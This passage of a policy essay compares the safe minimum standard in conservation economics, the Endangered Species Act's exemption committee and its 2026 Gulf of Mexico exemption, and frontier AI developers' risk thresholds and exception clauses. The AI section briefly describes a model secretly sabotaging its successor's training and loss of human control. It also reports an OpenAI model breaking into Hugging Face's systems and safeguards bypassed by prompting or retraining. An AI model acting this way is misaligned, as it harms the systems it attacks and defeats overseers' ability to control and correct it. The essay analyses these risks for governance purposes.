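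Trust law offers a precedent for caution. Bishop and Scott quote a legal treatise that requires more of a trustee than the prudence "which a business man would exercise in trade or speculation". A good expected return would not excuse a trustee in court for gambling with a child's inheritance. Bishop and Scott infer that people who see themselves as trustees for later generations should put conserving what they have ahead of maximising growth.

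The analogy is less helpful on cost. A trustee may not use the fund to pay her own bills, which suggests that the exception should be narrow. But she can usually charge the fund for the expense of looking after it, whereas people who protect a species have to pay for the protection themselves, at least at first. Trust law gives little guidance on how much of her own money a trustee should sacrifice.

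### The case for expected value

Most environmental economists have seen no need for a floor. They would estimate a probability for each outcome, even if only by judgement, and protect the plant if the probability that it matters, times L, is greater than C. Expected value gives the same answer in the insurance and lottery games, and it does not require people to spend 9.99 on a remote danger.

These economists can also account for irreversibility through option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. (Some economists call this quasi-option value and use "option value" for the extra amount people will pay to avoid risk.) Suppose the plant has an 8 per cent chance of mattering. Logging the valley now has an expected loss of 0.8, which is less than the cost of 1 for preserving the plant permanently, so a simple comparison favours logging. But if a year's delay costs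 0.1, laboratory tests during that year could show whether the plant matters. Suppose they will. If the plant matters, people pay 1 to preserve it, and if not, they log the valley. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 plus 8 per cent of 1, or 0.18, so waiting is by far the best option even without a floor.

An option-value calculation can therefore recommend a great deal of caution. However, it protects the plant only while people expect to learn something worth the delay, and it still needs the 8 per cent figure. It can also favour delaying protection because, as Clarke points out, money spent on protection may be impossible to recover. Clarke adds that economists cannot say in advance which of the two effects is larger.

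Expected-value estimates have sometimes put a low price on extinction. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that an additional species was worth about $33,000 to pharmaceutical research. They put the present value of the loss from the extinction of a quarter of the world's species at $111 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of the present value of gross world product. Bishop and Scott object that the estimate covers only medicines and leaves out crops, energy and the ecosystems that support life. The estimate also discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, so a dollar lost a century from now counts for about five cents today. Craft and Simpson later concluded that the value depends on the economic model and its inputs.

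The two sides may be closer than they appear. Margolis and Nævdal, in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, derived conditions under which a safe minimum standard is the best policy by standard economic criteria, and others under which an analyst can dismiss it. They found that checking these conditions takes quite limited information. Rolfe (1995), in *Ulysses Revisited*, doubted that the standard could act as an independent check on cost-benefit analysis, because both rely on the same social preferences. If voters care little about a species, an analyst will assign it a low value, and the same voters will soon find the cost of saving it unacceptable.

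### How much each rule would pay

Each formal rule contains its own limit on cost. The table shows the highest cost of preserving the plant that each rule allows when L is 10.

| Rule | Insurance game | Lottery game |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 10 | Nothing |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 5 |
| Least favourable probability between 5 and 30 per cent | 3 | 0.5 |
| Expected value with a probability of 8 per cent, ignoring option value | 0.8 | 0.8 |

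These limits all depend on the size of the possible loss, whereas the override Bishop proposed applies when the cost is "unacceptably large", which depends on what people today can fairly be asked to bear. Every row of the table would give a poor country and a rich one the same limit for the same loss, even if paying it would cause hunger in the poor country and go almost unnoticed in the rich one. Palmini comes closest to Bishop. He holds that the standard depends on how much people give up by not developing, and that developers have to make the case for going ahead. But his rule decides the exception by calculation, which Bishop had wanted to avoid.

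The difference matters most when the possible loss is enormous. If L is the end of civilisation, half of L is more than any country could pay, so an exception would in effect never be justified under minimax regret. Much the same would be true under expected value unless the probability were tiny. Anyone who still wants an exception has to defend it on moral or political grounds.

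## The cost exception in practice: the US Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is probably the closest American law comes to a safe minimum standard, and since 1978 it has given officials a way to set its protections aside. Section 7 bars federal agencies from carrying out, funding or authorising anything likely to jeopardise the continued existence of an endangered or threatened species, or to damage habitat the government has designated as critical to it. The ban also covers private projects that need a federal permit.

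Before going ahead, the agency consults biologists at the National Marine Fisheries Service for marine species and at the Fish and Wildlife Service for most others. If they expect the project to jeopardize a species, they look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", a change that would let the project proceed without doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that such an alternative must be economically as well as technologically feasible. Cost therefore matters from the start, but at this stage it affects only how the agency protects the species.

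### From an absolute ban to a committee

The original ban made no exception for cost. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development corporation, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River when opponents sued over the snail darter, a small fish the dam threatened. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the work. The majority held that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", which made the ban an absolute limit.

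Congress amended the Act the same year, keeping the ban but creating the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad", to decide on exemptions. Randall's warning that people will abandon a standard if it requires too much of them fits this episode fairly well, since Congress allowed exemptions once the absolute ban threatened an expensive project.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, which reproduces the law, lists six federal officials on the Committee: the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. The President also appoints one member from each affected state, and these state members share one vote. An exemption needs at least five votes, cast in person. Since the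 President appoints every member, the Committee's independence depends largely on its procedure.

Under the ordinary route, the Committee must find all of the following:

1. There are no reasonable and prudent alternatives to the project.
2. The project's benefits "clearly outweigh" those of other courses of action that would conserve the species or its critical habitat, and the project is in the public interest.
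3. The project is of regional or national significance.
4. Neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources that would rule out the alternatives.

The Committee must also order measures to reduce the harm, such as captive breeding or buying habitat, and the applicant pays for them. Only a federal agency, a state governor or a permit applicant may apply for an exemption. The Interior or Commerce Secretary then holds a formal hearing and writes a report. The Committee's meetings and records must be open to the public. The process can take 190 days from the application, or longer if the parties agree.

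Suppose an oil company needs a federal lease to drill among the condors' nests. If it could reach the oil by drilling sideways from several miles away, its application would fail the first test, however valuable the oil. If it could not, the Committee would compare the benefits of drilling with those of a plan that saved the condor, and a narrow advantage for drilling would not be enough. This comparison is closer to cost-benefit analysis than Bishop's clause about "unacceptably large" costs is. The other tests narrow the exception. The fourth addresses the incentive to make protection look expensive by disqualifying a company that starts building and then argues that stopping would waste its investment.

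A second route skips all four tests. Section 7(j) provides that the Committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary "for reasons of national security". The law does not define those reasons or require the finding to take any particular form. (A third route, which nobody has used, lets the President exempt certain rebuilding projects after a disaster.)

### Three decisions under the ordinary test

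Before 2026 the Committee had decided three cases, all by the ordinary route (Kranz, 2026, *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*). In early 1979 it unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, who sat on the Committee as chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, observed that the dam was 95 per cent complete and still not worth the cost of finishing. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the Committee would have treated a project with large benefits. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway in a spending law, which President Carter signed.

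Also in early 1979, the Committee unanimously exempted the Grayrocks Dam in the Platte River basin, which biologists expected to jeopardise the whooping crane. The dam's backers had agreed to help maintain the cranes' habitat downstream, and the Committee made the exemption conditional on that settlement.

The third case concerned logging in Oregon. The Fish and Wildlife Service had found that 52 timber sales planned by the Bureau of Land Management would jeopardise the northern spotted owl. The Bureau sought exemptions for 44 of them. Thirty-one did not qualify, and in May 1992 a divided Committee exempted the other 13. Environmental groups challenged the decision in a federal appeals court, alleging that the White House had privately lobbied members. The court held that the Committee could not base its decisions on secret conversations and ordered a hearing into the allegations. The Bureau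 then withdrew the sales, so the court never decided whether the exemptions themselves were sound.

Applicants started the process three more times between 1979 and 1986 and then withdrew. In nearly fifty years, the ordinary route produced two grants, and only the Grayrocks decision determined what happened to a project. Two of the three cases that reached a decision succeeded at least in part, so the small number of grants does not show that almost nobody could pass the tests. Grants were rare mainly because few agencies needed to apply. The Congressional Research Service explains that biologists usually either find no jeopardy or identify an alternative that the agency can accept.

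### Evidence that protection is usually cheap

This pattern fits Ciriacy-Wantrup's assumption that the standard would cost little to meet. In *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, Robert Berrens and colleagues (1998) examined this assumption in two cases under the Act involving critical habitat for endangered fishes, one in the Colorado River system and the other in the system of its tributary, the Virgin River. Water left in a river for fish may be unavailable to farms, towns and power stations when they want it. Using models of the regional economies, they compared output with and without the protection and estimated a loss of a small fraction of one per cent of regional output in both cases.

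They judged the Act consistent with the safe minimum standard because it starts from protection and treats excessive cost as grounds for an exception. They had in mind a different exception from the Committee's. When the government designates critical habitat, it may leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it. It may not leave the area out if the species would then become extinct, whatever the cost of including it.

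Their estimates support the presumption of low cost better than they support any particular version of the rule, because every version would probably protect the fish at that cost. Losses can also be serious for a single irrigation district or town even when the regional total is small.

### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

The national-security route was first used in March 2026, to exempt the entire federal oil and gas programme in the Gulf of Mexico.

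In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the programme was likely to jeopardise Rice's whale, of which only about 50 remain, because ships serving the industry might strike the whales. It identified an alternative based mainly on technology to reduce the strikes. Because this alternative existed, an ordinary application would probably have failed the first test.

The finding of jeopardy was in dispute. Environmental groups sued the agency for underestimating the danger, while Louisiana and the oil industry sued it for exaggerating. In January 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana ruled for the state and the industry because of flaws in the agency's data and methods on vessel risk, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fisheries Service’s Data Deemed Flawed on Oil Impact to Species* (2026). He sent the agency's opinion back for revision but left it in force in the meantime.

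On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the Interior Secretary that national security required an exemption. The Committee met on 31 March and granted it unanimously. The six signatories of its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), were all federal officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, members read prepared statements and generally thought Hegseth's finding left them no discretion to refuse.

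| | Oregon timber sales, 1991–92 | Gulf oil and gas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Bureau of Land Management, by application | Defense Secretary, by letter |
| Scope | 44 timber sales | All activity under the federal programme, across about 95 million acres |
| First public notice to vote | More than seven months | 15 days |
| Formal evidence hearing | Yes | No |
| What the Committee had to decide | Whether each sale met the tests | Whether the Defense Secretary had made the finding |
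| Result | 13 sales exempted by a split vote | Everything exempted by a unanimous vote |

The meeting was short. Wyner (2026), in *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, puts it at 15 minutes, while Legal Newsline reports 32 minutes of discussion. The Committee's order does not give its length.

The Gulf exemption was the third the Committee had granted, if the 13 timber sales are counted as one decision. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump’s Cabinet Condemns Rice’s Whale to Extinction* (2026) called it "the first such exemption in the law's 53-year history", which is true only of exemptions for national security.

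### The administration's case and its critics'

Hegseth argued mainly that a lawsuit might lead a court to strike down the fisheries agency's opinion, which would disrupt drilling and endanger critical infrastructure. He added that domestic oil supports the economy and the country's position abroad, and that some military bases get fuel directly from Gulf refineries. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico* quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum calling Gulf energy "indispensable to our nation's strength". The request came during a war with Iran that had disrupted oil shipping.

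The legal risk was real, since a federal court in Maryland had struck down the previous opinion in August 2024, partly because the agency had underestimated the danger of oil spills. But the judge delayed the ruling's effect to give the agency time to write a new opinion (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*). The court had thus enforced the Act without shutting down oil and gas activity in the Gulf. Courts might not do so every time, but the precedent makes it harder to see why the whole programme needed a lasting exemption.

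The environmental law group Earthjustice argues in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that there was no conflict to resolve, since the Act had not led the government to deny any permit or reject any development plan in the Gulf. Martha Collins of Healthy Gulf, a conservation group in New Orleans, told Legal Newsline that no government had claimed the exemption during longer and larger wars, or after the attacks of September 2001. Legal Planet's *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026) sets out the argument that, by Hegseth's reasoning, virtually anything that affects the national economy would count as national security.

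The administration can reply that it did not remove every safeguard. The Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no comparable exemption, still covers Rice's whale, and the Committee's order requires the industry to continue the protective measures already in the programme. However, the fisheries agency had found jeopardy even with those measures in place. Its alternative was meant to provide the extra protection the whale needed, but the order does not expressly require anyone to adopt it.

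### What the courts can review

Most of the litigation so far has been about which court should hear it. A judge in Washington refused to stop the meeting in advance. In June 2026 the Maryland court dismissed the challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot. On 23 November a judge dismissed a conservation coalition's suit against the exemption, ruling that such cases belong in the federal appeals courts, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the exemption is lawful, and it remained in effect.

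Even the right court may not be able to do much. Kranz notes that judges often think it is not their role to review the government's factual claims about national security. If a court found that the Committee had broken its procedures, the members might just have to meet again and grant the same exemption, because the law requires it once the Defense Secretary has made his finding. In the timber case, by contrast, the Committee had to justify its decision on a public record, so the alleged private lobbying could have undermined that decision.

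The ordinary route comes close to the "serious and searching decision process" that Randall and Farmer proposed. An applicant has to present evidence in public, opponents can contest it, and at least five officials must agree that the project passes every test. Under the security route, the only decision that matters is made by one official, who need not compare the cost of protection with anything. For decades, successive governments held back from using this route, which hid how easy it was to use. An exception in an AI rule could mislead in the same way if it combined strict tests with an easier way round them, so its easiest route deserves as much attention as its strictest. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

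Congress could narrow the Act's national security exemption without abolishing it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could define "reasons of national security" or specify what the Secretary must base the finding on. A group of House Democrats has instead introduced the Protect Gulf Life Act, which would restore the protections in the Gulf.

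## Where AI developers set the level of intolerable risk

The companies that build frontier AI mostly write their own risk limits, test their own models and judge for themselves whether a model has reached a limit. In the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, Congress wrote the limit, and an agency that wants an exemption has to apply to a committee of officials.

### The promise made in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to monitor how close their models come to those thresholds. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

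The text, as AGORA reproduces it, does not set one level of intolerable risk for all companies. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations.

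The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten were original signatories, and the others were NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

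Some of the published frameworks contain no threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither, nor did it set conditions for halting deployment.

Thresholds are no longer purely voluntary, though California and the EU both still let companies choose the level. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

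### From a threat to a decision

A company starts with a threat model, a description of how the harm would come about. In one threat model that several companies use, a person with basic scientific training tries to make a known biological weapon but would fail without expert help.

The company then works out what a model would have to do for the attempt to succeed. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the result is a Critical Capability Level, the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes.

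Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommend starting evaluations with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that are cheap to run. If the score suggests danger, experts should then question the model at length. Companies can also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers have to try hard to draw out a model's abilities, because attackers will try hard too. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what people may eventually get the model to do.

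If the model has reached the level, the company adds safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others, such as monitoring and account bans, make the deployed model harder to misuse. Testers then attack the safeguards to find out how much risk remains.

Finally, each developer designates who decides whether to go ahead. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then report to the board. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership decides after receiving advice from an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

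Developers therefore usually respond to a model reaching a threshold by adding safeguards rather than ending the project. The main exception is OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", which a model would reach if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

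A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is based on the model's expected harm, the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity.

Suppose a company will accept no more than one expected death a year from biological misuse of its model. Its analysts put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 a year and think an attack would kill 50,000 people. That is 5 expected deaths a year, so the company can't release the model. Safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten would reduce the figure to 0.5, and the company could then release it.

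But the analysts have little evidence for the 1 in 10,000 estimate. If the true chance could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the safeguarded model would cause between 0.005 and 5 expected deaths a year. The threshold of one death falls within that range, so the analysts cannot tell from the estimate whether the model is acceptable.

Raman and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by Leonie Koessler and others to define thresholds mainly in terms of risk. They agree that risk estimates are valuable, but warn that for rare or new kinds of catastrophe the estimates may span a very broad range and provide no clear line. They think this is one reason companies prefer capability thresholds, which do not require guesses about likelihood.

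Capability is an imperfect substitute for risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only fifty vetted laboratories can use it. A capability threshold also implies a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. A company that sets its threshold at helping novices, and not at helping people with doctorates, has in effect decided that it can tolerate the danger from helping the latter. Raman and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure when no single one is reliable.

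### How much harm counts as severe

Of the four best-known developers, only OpenAI quantifies the harm it most wants to prevent. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| Company | Harm the framework is mainly about | Main or lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Point of comparison |
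|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or destabilised global systems | Significant help to people with basic technical training | None stated at this level |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
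| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex laboratory work | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

An attack that killed 300 people would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it would exceed the 50-death figure in the company's legal framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework, the older of the two, was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

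In April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google does not quantify either term, so an outsider cannot tell whether an attack that killed 300 people would be significant or severe.

The points of comparison keep the standard from drifting. If a company compared each model only with the one before, ten successive releases could each increase the danger by a seemingly small 10 per cent and together multiply it by about 2.6. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and think it is especially bad for models with public weights, since nobody can withdraw the earlier releases that set the standard. A fixed comparison with 2021 avoids the problem when the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Google includes other companies' models in the comparison later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

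Meta has made its risk threshold easier to meet. Its earlier framework, which METR quotes, defined thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The new framework, released alongside Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), mostly defines them by whether the model could "substantially contribute". A model can do that even if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

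### Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the main barrier to making them is that few people know enough, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A model reaches the threshold if it can stand in for one of these people. The test case is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if the team could design and deploy such a weapon with the model's help, but would have had to recruit a world-leading specialist if it had only the best AI of 2023.

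Anthropic does not specify in advance exactly which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks AI is developing too fast for that. Evaluations can also show that today's model is below a threshold without showing how far below it the next model will be.

A model that crosses the lower threshold needs safeguards but can still be released. Even at the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers. It recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole, with safeguards and security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy included a promise to pause if adequate mitigations were not ready, but Anthropic dropped that promise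 when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic also reworded the higher threshold in May 2026 so that it more closely matched the threat the company was worried about (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 version referred to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance by greatly speeding up its existing work. It is hard to say which version is stricter, because the new one covers teams smaller than a state programme, but a model that only speeds up experts' work might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

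Raman and colleagues hold that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Anthropic's footnotes on budgets, degrees and the number of specialists help with this. Evaluators could still disagree about whether a model "functionally" replaces a specialist, especially since they can't test this by letting a team build the weapon.

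### Which of these harms are irreversible

The safe minimum standard guards against losses that people cannot undo, or would not pay to undo. Deaths in an epidemic are such losses, but the companies' criteria also cover some harms that people could repair. Both OpenAI and Meta require that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a sudden cyberattack that cost $300 billion could meet this criterion even if engineers later restored every system.

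A harm that builds up slowly meets the criterion only if there are no "feasible" ways to remedy it. Ciriacy-Wantrup counted the farmland under the Santa Clara Valley's suburbs as lost, although the damage was gradual, because getting it back would have cost too much. Gradual harms of this kind could come within the companies' frameworks if "feasible" takes cost into account, but many would not if it means only technically possible.

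Raman and colleagues want intolerable risk to include gradual harms. Their definition covers severe harm to human rights, inequality, and even "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They point out that large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic habits could change a society permanently without any single disaster. This is a reasonable objection to frameworks that cover only sudden catastrophes. However, testing a model for its effect on social norms is much harder than testing its knowledge of pathogens, and people disagree about which changes are unwelcome. Meta says it deals with gradual or partly remediable harms through other processes.

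The thresholds for loss of control match the conservation rule most closely. Meta defines loss of control as people losing the power to steer, change or switch off an AI system that could have a large effect on the world, when they "cannot feasibly regain" it. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly cause a large, irreversible increase in the risk of a later global catastrophe. For example, a model inside an AI company could secretly influence the training of the model that succeeds it. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed.

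Google bases its precautions partly on how well society could recover. It argues against very costly security for models that help with cyberattacks, because automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power might soon have far more capable systems that nobody could defend against.

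### How far the line is from the danger

A safe minimum standard includes a margin because nobody knows exactly where the critical zone begins. Raman and colleagues similarly advise AI developers to leave a margin, because risk estimates are uncertain, tests can miss a model's capabilities, and safeguards fail. They would set the intolerable-risk threshold roughly where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning one that is more than detectable, rather than waiting until the risk is severe. For models with public weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

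They also recommend that some thresholds be set without taking safeguards into account. When they wrote in early 2025, people could bypass virtually all safeguards with clever prompts or remove them with further training. The recommendation is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which a risk is intolerable only if a company has not adequately mitigated it.

Raman and colleagues say that a confidence interval overlapping the threshold should lead to a larger trial. Suppose a company sets its threshold at an uplift of 8 percentage points in how often novices complete a laboratory task. In a small trial, 10 per cent succeed without the model and 16 per cent with it, an uplift of 6 points with a confidence interval from 1 to 11. The model passes if the company compares the average uplift with the threshold, but fails if the company leaves a margin by using the upper end of the interval.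 Using the upper end also gives the company a reason to pay for a larger trial, because an imprecise result makes the model more likely to fail.

A wide margin also catches models that would have done no harm. A model that explains laboratory methods well enough to provide substantial uplift probably also helps many students and vaccine researchers. A wide margin can still be justified, but losing such benefits makes it harder to rely on Ciriacy-Wantrup's assumption that the standard will cost little to keep.

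The developers use several kinds of margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. If the critical level were a score of 80 and models gained up to 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70 would warn Google before a model crossed the critical level. This protects against fast progress, but not against an error in the critical level itself. Google defines that level as the minimum capability that severe harm requires, so its estimate would be too high if severe harm actually became possible at 65. For weapons, the new tracked levels give some protection against that mistake because they call for mitigations earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some mitigations before models reach the critical levels.

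OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed if it cannot rule out that a model has reached it, to allow for errors in measurement. For models that speed up AI research, it also has an early milestone, the "High" level, which a model reaches if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work it would need at the "Critical" level.

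Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how much further developers could scale up a model before it reached a threshold. In its log of updates, Anthropic admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024. Its May 2025 policy instead allowed a model to keep the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

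Ciriacy-Wantrup also doubted that a single figure could express a standard, so giving up the number did not necessarily depart from the conservation rule. But he responded to uncertainty by staying further from the critical zone. The phrase "sufficiently far" allows the same response but does not ensure it, and the distance becomes harder to judge as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Partly for that reason, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

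Some thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are set at the point where the danger begins, or after it. One of Google's critical levels applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has already made progress substantially faster. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the company observes or expects AI progress to double its earlier rate. If better algorithms and more computing power together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold in a year. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to define, and that it may be sensible to add earlier ones that are easier to measure.

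### Where probabilities come in

A safe minimum standard applies even if nobody can estimate how likely the harm is, and capability thresholds mostly do too. Testers can find that a model gives novices expert help with a pathogen without knowing how many novices would ever want that help. Google's weapons threshold is a partial exception because it refers to additional "expected harm", which by definition depends on probability.

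Companies consider likelihood again when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" that remains. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Google looks, among other things, at how often people have tried to misuse models of similar ability, and may accept weaker safeguards if attempts have been rare. That record provides little information about an attack that nobody has yet been able to carry out. Google gives no figure for an acceptable likelihood and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

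Two companies could agree that a model has crossed a capability threshold, see the same test results, and still make opposite decisions. Suppose testers get past the safeguards once in every 2,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. One company expects an attacker to give up after ten attempts, which gives the attacker about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through. The other expects the attacker to automate the work and make 2,000 attempts, which raises the chance to about 63 per cent. Neither company has much evidence about how persistent attackers will be.

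One provision in Meta's framework does not require such an estimate. Meta places a model in the strictest tier if the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. This includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound". The provision treats ignorance as a reason to stop, much as Ciriacy-Wantrup did, but it depends on Meta acknowledging its own ignorance.

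## When AI developers allow themselves to go past a threshold

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to stop if they could not keep a severe risk below their thresholds. The commitments make no exception for companies that find stopping too expensive or whose rivals carry on. But each company writes its own framework, and some have used theirs to set out in advance what they may do if a rival is less careful.

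### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI wrote such an exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had in mind a rival that releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. Attackers could then turn to the rival's model, so OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to protect the public. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may then adjust its requirements on four conditions:

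1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release has changed the risks.
2. It has assessed that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In its framework, OpenAI limits the adjustment to the affected capability area, so a rival's weak safeguards on biology would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its comparison with the rival.

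The condition about overall risk probably matters most. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attackers and the rival's stop only 50 per cent. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 50.5 per cent of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped 60 per cent, they would still be better than the rival's, but the attacker would succeed 70 per cent of the time, so the adjustment would fail the test of overall risk. It would pass if attackers could keep trying the rival's model until they got through, because OpenAI's safeguards would then make almost no difference, but OpenAI itself judges whether that is the case.

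OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step. The group could find a model's safeguards sufficient partly because a similar model is already on the market, without anyone announcing an exception. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it.

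The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 contains nothing like it, but OpenAI did not withdraw the older Preparedness Framework and presents the two documents as describing its practices together. It was still applying the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The clause may not last much longer, however. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI used the clause in the meantime, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

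OpenAI also accepted delays over Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models that the company meant to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

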